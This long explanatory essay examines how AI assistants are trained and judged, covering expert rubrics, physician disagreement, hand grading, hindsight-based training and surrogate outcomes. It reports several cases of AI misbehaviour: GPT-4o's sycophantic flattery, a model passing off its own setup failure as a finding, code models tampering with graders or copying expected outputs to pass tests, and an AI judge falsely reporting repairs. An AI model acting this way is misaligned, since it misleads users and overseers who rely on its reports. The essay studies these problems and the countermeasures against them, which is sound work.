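Experts also have an advantage because the answer usually isn't about them. A counselor who grades a reply to a stranger about a quarrel has no personal stake in who was right, so flattery aimed at the stranger should have less effect on the counselor. A few experts can serve millions of users because developers can reuse their judgments.

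### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh its users' approval against its own testers' doubts, as it describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for whether answers are correct, safe, consistent with its published rules and popular with users. For an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

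The clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with the update's other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

Before launch, the update generally did well in standard tests of the model's abilities and behavior. The small number of users who tried it in OpenAI's A/B tests also seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's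 impressions, and it chose to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

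OpenAI then committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned an early testing phase for volunteers.

This is weaker evidence for experts than it first seems. The testers noticed that something was wrong without identifying it, and OpenAI doesn't report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Without that number, nobody can say how much weight a vague warning deserves. Users also helped expose the problem once the model was out. The A/B tests could show that people liked the new version, but they didn't measure flattery.

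### Turning expert judgment into a score

It is hard to train a model on an expert's feeling that it is slightly off. Experts can make their judgment easier to use by writing a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should or should not contain. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 with rubrics written by physicians. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader marks whether the answer meets it.

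Here is an invented rubric for the question about lung reduction surgery, applied to the two answers that the patient might have received:

| Criterion | Points | Doctor's answer | AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a collapsed lung as the usual cause | +8 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that a tube can drain the air around the lung | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Tells the patient when to seek emergency care | +6 | Not met | Not met |
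| Suggests that the surgery might help | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Total, out of a possible 20 | | 14 | −8 |

A confident or sympathetic tone adds no points, because no criterion mentions it. Developers can use the total to test a model, or they can have a second AI model check answers against the criteria and use the total as a training signal. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) cites research on this and on having AI models write the rubrics. Having AI models write them saves money, but it removes the experts from the step where they contribute most.

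A model can learn to exploit rubrics too. Rubrics tend to favor long answers, because an answer that mentions more is likely to meet more criteria. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while AI models typically write 200 to 500. To offset the advantage of length, HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench with 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, has a length-adjusted score. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses that score in its comparisons.

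An answer with a dangerous mistake can also score well by collecting enough minor points. To guard against this, WHBench gives 6 points for passing a key safety criterion and deducts 5 for failing it, but deducts only 1 for a formatting fault. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases, gives no credit to answers below a threshold physicians helped set. In PhysicianBench, where AI agents work with patient records, a run succeeds only if it passes both the rubric and an automatic check of what the agent did to the record.

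On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored higher than doctors with unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Doctors may still be fit to judge such a model, because people can often recognize a good answer that they would not have written, and a rubric can include points that a single doctor would forget. Some of the model's lead may also come from giving more thorough answers than busy clinicians do, although the length adjustment should limit that.

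### How far experts agree

If experts disagree about whether an answer is good, a developer has to decide whose judgment to use. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each about whether one answer met one criterion. Two physicians graded most answers on each criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

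The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two graders who did so at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. The physicians' agreement was therefore only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The disagreement did not come from a few bad graders. Differences in how lenient the physicians were accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split in 28.0% of cases where the question was vague or left out important facts, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain.

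Developers could reduce disagreement somewhat by giving graders the missing facts, but Borgohain and Mariathas found that uncertainty from missing facts explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest remains unexplained. Physicians may simply be inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

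Such inconsistency is a reason to use several experts. Suppose that every case has a right verdict and that all physicians are equally accurate and err independently. Agreement of 77.5% would then mean each physician is right about 87% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 95% of the time. But physicians who learned from the same textbooks probably share some mistakes.

### Epoch's hand grading and AI graders

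Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports, with about as much context as a new employee and no human help. Epoch scored the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

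Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe an error that experienced graders can catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the models' text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A user who had never run such an experiment might well have found the result interesting.

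In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six newer models. None met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single index, and Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on it, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable on the index but scored 17 points lower when graded by hand.

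| Model | Round | Benchmark index | Hand grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |

If the two rounds are comparable, both companies' models improved on the index, but only Anthropic's improved at Epoch's work. The experts evidently noticed something that the benchmarks didn't measure. With so few tasks, though, luck may account for part of the gap.

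Other experts have reached a different ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, developed with 14 specialist partners. Epoch's staff and these specialists could both be right about their own work, so a claim that experts prefer a model is of little use unless it specifies which experts and which tasks.

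Hand grading is slow, so developers often use AI models in place of experts. HealthBench's automatic grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. But a grader can match experts on most answers and still be consistently biased on some. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and sometimes increased it.

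A developer who trained a model on such a grader's scores could therefore teach it to write like the grader. Specific criteria should help, because a grader's preferences in style have less influence when it only has to check whether an answer names a collapsed lung than when it has to pick the better of two essays. Using a grader from a different company might also help. ClinConsensus uses two graders, GPT-5.1 and a smaller model trained under physicians' supervision. Someone still has to compare the graders with experts from time to time, especially on answers that the grading models wrote themselves.

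### When expertise deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgment, while fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions within seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a long time to learn those cues, with prompt and clear feedback.

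Nurses who care for premature babies can meet both conditions, and some can recognize an infection before blood tests do. People who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead generally do not, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein warn that experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, and that someone can be skilled at one part of a job but not another.

These two conditions help sort the judgments that developers ask experts to make. A doctor who drains the air around a lung soon sees whether it worked, but when grading an AI's reply to a stranger, the same doctor never learns whether the stranger understood or followed it. The doctor's judgment of the medical facts therefore deserves more trust than a guess about how the patient will react. Advice about quarrels meets neither condition well, since counselors may hear only one side and the results can take years to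 appear.

OpenAI's testers are somewhere in between. They get feedback soon after a launch, but OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, which gave them few chances to learn which kinds of unease matter. AI researchers may have even less practice at predicting how chatbots influence people, which could be why most of those Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted the wrong effect.

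Experts will make mistakes even under good conditions. A developer can reduce these mistakes by relying on their intuition mainly where they have had feedback, and by testing it against known answers elsewhere. The rubric about the collapsed lung needs little intuition, because anyone can look up the treatment. Borgohain and Mariathas cite researchers who similarly suggest, in discussing HealthBench, that tests based on expert opinion instead of published clinical guidelines may produce more disagreement.

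### Capture and paternalism

Experts can also serve interests other than the user's. Doctors may favor answers that send people to doctors, and a developer chooses and pays the experts who grade its models. OpenAI released HealthBench Professional together with its product ChatGPT for Clinicians and announced that its own model had beaten doctors on the test. Even if the result is correct, outsiders may want to check how OpenAI chose the cases and criteria.

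Publishing the material makes such checks possible. Borgohain and Mariathas could measure disagreement among HealthBench's physicians because OpenAI had released their individual judgments. HealthBench's design was also open to examination, so ClinConsensus could identify that it did not cover Chinese clinical guidelines and provide a test that did. When a company keeps its rubrics private, the public has to trust the experts and the company's choice of them without being able to check either.

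Paternalism is harder to avoid, because rubrics contain value judgments as well as facts. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify HealthBench's criteria, and by majority vote about 70% were normative, meaning that they called for such a judgment. Physicians disagreed most often about criteria on asking the user for more context (30.0% of cases), followed by those on emergency referrals (25.8%). How readily an assistant should send someone to a hospital depends partly on how much risk that person will accept. A doctor can estimate the risk but has no special authority to decide whether avoiding it is worth a night in an emergency room.

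An assistant that states the risk and lets the patient decide still has to choose how strongly to word its warning. Many people will not say how they feel about risk, so someone has to choose a default.

### Standards that fit a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI's defaults should come from its social role. It rejects preferences as the basic target, whether one user's or everyone's combined. People form preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change over time and conflict across situations. A score fitted to past choices may work for a narrow task but is a poor guide for a general assistant.

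People already judge one another by role. If a student asks an AI tutor for the answer to a homework problem and gets a hint, the tutor has probably done its job, even if the student gives it a thumbs-down. An engineer who asks a general assistant the same question and gets a hint has good reason to give a thumbs-down. The two ratings look identical, so developers need to know the AI's role to tell which one should change its behavior.

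Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want different standards for different systems, with general-purpose assistants held to the ideal of a good assistant. They also want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate and agree on the standards. This would include people who never rate an answer, such as the other person in each quarrel that Cheng and colleagues studied, who had an interest in what the chatbot said but no way to rate it.

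Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think adding up everyone's preferences would not produce such an agreement, because it mixes people's judgments about whether an answer meets a particular standard with everything else they like or dislike about it. A rater may see that a reply reveals a friend's secret and still prefer it because it is funny. They would ask about the standard separately and look for principles that people with different interests could each accept. They offer this as a research agenda, and the difficult part is getting millions of people with conflicting interests to agree on anything specific enough to train on.

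*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the institutions around AI. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement in a recommendation system, daily active users for the system's owner, and quarterly revenue in the market. Each step loses more of what the user cared about. An assistant with excellent standards may therefore not keep them for long if its developer earns more when people talk to it more.

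Edelman and colleagues also criticize how developers represent values. When someone puts career before relationships, for example, the choice alone doesn't show whether they are following an ambition or giving in to pressure. Written principles express values directly, but Edelman and colleagues argue that plain text has no structure that separates a value from a slogan. Vague principles then need constant patching as new situations arise. Their example is an AI moderator that bans members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

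Their alternative is *thick models of value*, which would record what people find important, why, and how one value supports another. The values cards that Klingefjord and colleagues collected are an early attempt. An assistant with such a model might work out that someone asking about health cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible.

Edelman and colleagues concede that their approach is still mostly theoretical. It also requires someone to decide which wants are values and which are fads or addictions. Their complaint about text seems only partly fair, because outsiders can at least read a written rule and catch a company breaking it.

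### The rules that companies publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's staff write its Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, is the main author, and colleagues and several Claude models contributed to it or commented on drafts.

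Both companies have also consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles and trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025, OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world and made some changes where the two differed. The companies ran these exercises themselves and kept the final say, so the exercises fell well short of the negotiated agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind.

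The two documents largely agree on flattery. In the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its assistant to help users rather than flatter them or always agree with them. The facts in an answer should stay the same however the user words the question, and a user who asks for criticism should get constructive feedback. Anthropic tells Claude not to be sycophantic and asks it to be tactful without giving up honesty.

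Anthropic's constitution says that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, and that Claude should care about users' well-being without being paternalistic. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. OpenAI added a related rule in October 2025 that discourages its assistant from contributing to isolation or emotional reliance.

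Publishing a rule does not make a model follow it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, but no launch test checked for it. A developer can easily test the rule about facts by adding a wrong guess to a question, as Shapira and colleagues did, and seeing whether the answer changes.

A rule about long-term interests is much harder to test. Suppose a programmer asks Claude for code every day. An expert who reads the conversations can check whether the code works, but cannot tell whether the programmer is saving time or slowly losing a skill they will need in their next job.

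## The case for downstream outcomes

To find out whether Claude had helped the programmer, a developer could wait and see how that next job goes. Using downstream outcomes as the target means judging advice by whether the people who act on it end up better off than they would have been otherwise. Confident wording can change what a baker thinks of an answer about cake pans, but it can't stop batter for a 9-by-13-inch pan from overflowing a 9-inch round one.

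Most people also ask because they want a particular outcome. The baker wants a cake, and the patient with air trapped under the skin wants the air gone. But the developer usually doesn't find out whether either of them got it.

### Rating advice after seeing the result

Someone who rates an answer right after reading it has to guess how things will turn out, and the answer itself shapes the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters a simulated result first. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation, which look like this in simplified form:

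- foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s, a)
- hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s, a)

Here s is a way the world might be, a is what the user does after the conversation, and U is how well that action turns out. The two values differ in their probabilities: the foresight value uses b(s), what the user believes after talking to the AI, while the hindsight value uses P(s), which comes from a *world model*, an AI model that predicts outcomes without seeing the conversation. The AI's answer can therefore change the user's beliefs and actions but not P(s).

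In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. Suppose the shopper believes whatever the chatbot says. A purchase that meets the requirement at the lowest price is worth 1, one that doesn't meet it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0.

| Chatbot's answer | What the shopper does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
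|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the sets have 8K | Buys the cheaper of the two | 1 | −1 |
| None of the sets has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight rewards the lie, while training on hindsight rewards the truth. Liang and colleagues rightly stress that the world model doesn't have to be perfect, because the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort predictions it can't influence. But those predictions can still be inaccurate enough to reward the lie. If the world model gave the set a 20% chance of having 8K, buying it would be worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and training would still favor honesty. If it gave a 60% chance, buying would be worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and training would favor the lie.

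To train a chatbot this way, the researchers had a simulated shopper talk to it and choose a product. The world model then showed whether the product met the shopper's requirement, and a simulated rater who knew the results compared two such shopping trips. The rest of the training was the same as in ordinary RLHF.

There were ten kinds of product. For each trip, the researchers drew up three options, each with a price and eight features, which the chatbot could see but the shopper had to ask about. They scored each trip with a formula that the rater never saw:

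- 0 if the shopper buys nothing
- −1 if the product fails the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any product that meets the requirement, divided by the price paid

With qualifying televisions at $1,438 and $1,860, for example, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and the dearer one about 0.77.

In simulation, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but made the advice worse. One model ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its shoppers' utility was −0.71. With hindsight training, the same model's satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the chatbot's own small model served as the world model.

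### What human shoppers thought

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, with half using each. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

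| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were practically the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. But people who used the RLHF chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, which would have scored 0. Their ratings fell by more than a point once they saw the result.

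Immediate ratings had no detectable correlation with utility, positive or negative, among people who used the RLHF chatbot, but they correlated positively with utility among people who used the hindsight-trained one. Honest answers apparently gave people a better basis for rating the service, even before they saw what they had bought.

The test favored hindsight in several ways. The researchers told participants what they needed, so nobody had to work out what they wanted, and nobody changed their mind later. Participants chose among prewritten replies and learned the truth within minutes. The chatbots had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Simulated raters supplied all the training data, though their preferences matched those of most human participants in all ten scenarios that Liang and colleagues checked.

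The rater also sees only the outcome of the shopper's choice. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, at $950 and $770, but a hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The shopper bought it and the racks adjusted as promised, so the outcome would not show that the shopper had overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues also tried showing raters the facts about every option, which would expose the problem, but people outside a simulation rarely learn what would have happened had they chosen differently.

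### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check a model's answers without a simulation or a rater. It can compare the final answer to a math problem with the known one, or check every step of a proof written in a formal language. For code, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a minimal version of this check, in which the program runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail or take longer than three seconds.

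A model can't earn a reward like this by flattering someone. But the reward depends entirely on the tests, and a model can learn to pass them without doing the work, for example by tampering with the grading program, stopping some of the tests from running, or copying expected outputs from a public test set into its code.

Developers now treat this as a security problem. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of long programming projects, runs an agent's code under an account that can't change the score or read the expected outputs. If fewer tests run than expected, the agent scores zero. For some tasks based on public tests, the graders also change the numbers so memorized answers fail.

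Other checks reintroduce judgment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a second AI model inspected code that had passed its tests, and any code it classed as cheating scored zero. AI judges also looked for the opposite fault, hidden tests that required things the task had never mentioned.

AI judges can be poor at judging whether a test works. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), researchers looked for wrong programs that passed a task's tests, then had AI models write new tests to catch them. Of these new tests, 61.9% rejected the correct solution. An AI judge also assessed whether each new test accepted the correct solution and rejected the wrong one. It said yes in 61 cases that could be settled by running the code, and was wrong in 30 of them. It reported that seven faulty tasks had been repaired, when only one had.

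The remedy there was to run the tests on both solutions instead of asking a model about them. That worked because a correct solution was available for comparison, but nobody has a correct answer when a user asks whether to change careers.

### From working code to software people use

Passing a valid test is only one step toward a downstream outcome for code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared their output at several stages. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

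| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article by Eastwood from MIT's business school, says the figure for releases leaves out any effect of agents that work alone, because they can't release software themselves. The number of new apps also grew in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow.

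A company might see no benefit from its AI tools if it counted users, even if it would think they had greatly increased its output when it counted lines of code. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching products, so the small effect on releases doesn't mean that the AI's code was bad. They could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and could not tell whether the new apps were poor or users hadn't found them.

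This makes releases a bad training signal for a coding model. If a good program sits unreleased for a month because a reviewer is on vacation, the model would get a low score for a delay it didn't cause.

### Whether the advice made the difference

Personal advice makes it even harder to tell what caused an outcome. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received some suggestions.

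Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. But the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed their problems felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up the difference had disappeared.

Without a control group, the personal advice would have looked effective, because people who followed it improved more than those who didn't, by 0.11 on the researchers' well-being scale. They also rated the advice about 1 point higher on a 5-point scale when asked whether it had made them feel better. But in the control group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't, and their ratings were also about 1 point higher. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes are more likely both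 to take advice and to feel better. People who say they followed advice may also be inclined to say it worked.

This is a problem for hindsight ratings outside the laboratory. A shopper can see whether a television has 8K resolution, but someone who feels better three weeks after a conversation cannot know how they would have felt without it. Even a sincere, well-considered rating based on real experience may credit the chatbot with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

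The experiment doesn't show that AI advice is useless. It had no comparison group without a conversation, each participant had only one, and participants self-reported whether they had followed the advice. Well-being may also be the wrong measure, since someone who asked how to negotiate a raise may have got one without feeling happier.

Changes in ratings over time can also mislead a developer. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with an AI model about relationships on five consecutive days. Some used a version personalized with information from a survey or from earlier conversations. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than personalization did. A developer who added personalization and saw ratings change over the week might attribute the change to the new feature when it came from familiarity.

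Random assignment solves much of this problem. If a developer gives two versions of an assistant to randomly chosen groups, differences between people average out, and any remaining gap in outcomes is probably due to the assistant. But the comparison shows only which version did better overall, not which of its thousands of answers helped. Training works best with a score for each answer, so group averages alone may let a developer choose between two finished models but not train one.

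### Early signs of late results

Two or three weeks is also a short time in which to judge advice about a career. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far a rating can mislead if the rater sees only the first N steps of what follows. Their formula discounts later results, multiplying the value of each step by γ, a number slightly below 1, for every step into the future. The share of all possible value that falls after step N is then

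γ^(N+1)

If each step is a week and γ is 0.98, three weeks of follow-up miss 92% of the possible value, and a year misses 34%.

Simulation can shorten the wait for outcomes on some questions. *ReLiveGym* (2026) places AI agents in several weeks of replayed history and can show them the recorded outcomes of their decisions at the end of each simulated day. Stanford's business school describes research that simulated the lifetime savings of people who take an AI's financial advice. Many of the simulated savers retired with more than $1 million, while about 40% of the real people who wrote the questions had less than $10,000. But real people may not follow good advice for 40 years, and no historical record shows how a marriage would have gone if one partner had apologized.

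The usual alternative is a *surrogate*, an early measure that stands in for a late outcome. Cancer researchers, for instance, may use the size of a tumor to stand in for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. In its simplest form,

estimated long-term effect = Σ (effect on each early measure) × (weight of that measure)

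The weights come from older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome. Suppose a job-search assistant raises applications by 4 a month and interviews by 0.5 a month. If each extra monthly application in those records predicts $50 more in yearly earnings five years later, and each extra monthly interview predicts $1,000 more, the estimated effect is 4 × $50 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $700 a year.

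Athey and colleagues list three assumptions behind such an estimate:

- *Unconfoundedness* means that the people who got the assistant did not differ in relevant ways from those who didn't, once the researchers allow for what they knew about them beforehand. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy* means that the assistant affects later earnings only through the early measures.
- *Comparability* means that the early measures predict earnings in the same way for the people in the experiment as for those in the older records.

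Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. If the assistant wins people interviews by exaggerating their experience, they may soon lose the jobs they get, and the $700 estimate will be far too high. The basic method can't detect this, because the older records don't show who used the assistant and the experiment doesn't yet show later earnings.

The method can work well when the assumptions hold. Athey and colleagues tested it on a California job-training program whose nine-year results were already known. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and estimated them from early results there and records from three other sites. Six quarters of data gave an estimate close to the true long-term effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting for the long-term results. They suggest building a library of surrogates that have passed such tests,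 which doesn't yet exist for AI advice.

### When the early sign points the wrong way

The best-known warning about surrogates comes from medicine. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack. *Reactive oxygen species-targeted therapeutic interventions for atrial fibrillation* explains that patients with these beats were more likely to die suddenly and that certain drugs suppressed the beats, so doctors had reason to expect the drugs to save lives.

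The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this on 1,498 patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that 755 took one of two such drugs and 743 took a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early, after an average follow-up of 10 months, because patients on the drugs were dying at about 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo. Their risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm was 3.6 times as high.

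*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs to illustrate the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Such drugs can cause dangerous heart rhythms, so they could kill in a way that counting extra beats did not capture. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* gives another example, a drug that helped patients with severe sepsis recover from shock within 72 hours but increased deaths.

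Advice could fail in the same way. Suppose people who calm down soon after a quarrel usually have better relationships later. A developer might then train a chatbot to calm people down. If the chatbot does this by telling them they were right, they may never apologize, and the relationship may suffer even though the surrogate improved.

Companies with large websites have tested how often early and late results disagree. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, largely agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision at two weeks would have matched the one at two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) argues that Netflix gains more from running many quick tests than it loses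 by not waiting for long-term results.

But the exceptions include changes to content quality, the case most like AI advice. When Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant, people searched more at first because they had to reword their queries, but they gradually came back less often. A chatbot that gives incomplete answers might also look popular because users have to keep asking follow-up questions.

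Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even if a company can afford only a few. These experiments would let a developer check whether early measures, including ratings, move in the same direction as long-term outcomes, and perhaps correct them where they don't. Estimates from surrogates can look more precise than the long-term results, as they did in California, but that precision does not account for the risk that an assumption behind them is false.

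### Who sees the outcomes, and who chooses them

To measure downstream outcomes, a developer has to collect information about users' lives. Demirer and colleagues relied partly on Microsoft's internal records of when programmers first used its tools. A similar study of relationship advice would need data on who had apologized, who had moved out and who was seeing a doctor. Many users would reasonably refuse to share that, and a company that collected it without asking would harm the people it was trying to help.

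Volunteers are a better source. About 95% of the participants in Luettgau and colleagues' study returned for the follow-up, so researchers can collect such information with consent. But people who agree to take part in a study may differ from those who don't. Short tests on websites have a similar weakness because they mostly include very active users. The people who got an assistant's worst advice may have stopped using it and may not answer surveys.

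Developers and models can also game outcomes once those outcomes become targets. An expert at the workshop gave the example of a company that learns that users active after 7 days are usually still active after 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every 7 days, more users will be active at day 7, but not necessarily at day 60. Self-reported outcomes are also open to the kind of influence that Carroll and colleagues describe.

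Finally, somebody has to decide which outcomes count and how much. For the companies at the workshop, the long-term outcome was usually whether people kept using the product. A chatbot could meet that standard because its advice is good or because its users have become dependent on it.

Even the simple formula for shoppers contains a judgment about risk. Suppose a television has a probability p of meeting the requirement and would be the cheapest one to do so. Recommending it is worth p − (1 − p) on average, which is better than recommending nothing whenever p is above 50%. If a failed purchase counted as −3 instead of −1, p would have to be above 75%. Data on televisions can't determine which penalty is right, because that depends on how much the shopper would mind a bad purchase.

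Other choices affect more than one person. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to an AI and £30.40 without advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the AI did reduce donations by £5, that would not show that its advice was bad. The donors would have kept £5 that would otherwise have gone to the charity, and someone would still have to decide whether the assistant was working only for the donors or also for people at risk of malaria.

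## Whether wants can be recovered from biased choices

User data might be enough to build an alignment target if a developer could work out what people really want from their choices and ratings, mistakes included. The developer could then remove the effects of flattery or impatience and train on what was left. But if the developer can't tell from the data which choices are mistakes, it has to add something, such as facts about the world, other people's judgment or a rule about which of a user's wants should count.

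### An impulsive and a reflective user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it, not knowing that the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Platforms likewise see what users do, but not whether they are glad they did it. In the paper's model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misjudging what they want.

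A user looks through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. If an item appeals to the user's impulsive system, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective system decides whether to stay. The result depends on four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the user, on reflection, while the user still wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
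- q is the chance, after each item, that the user still wants more on reflection.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to see another, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*.

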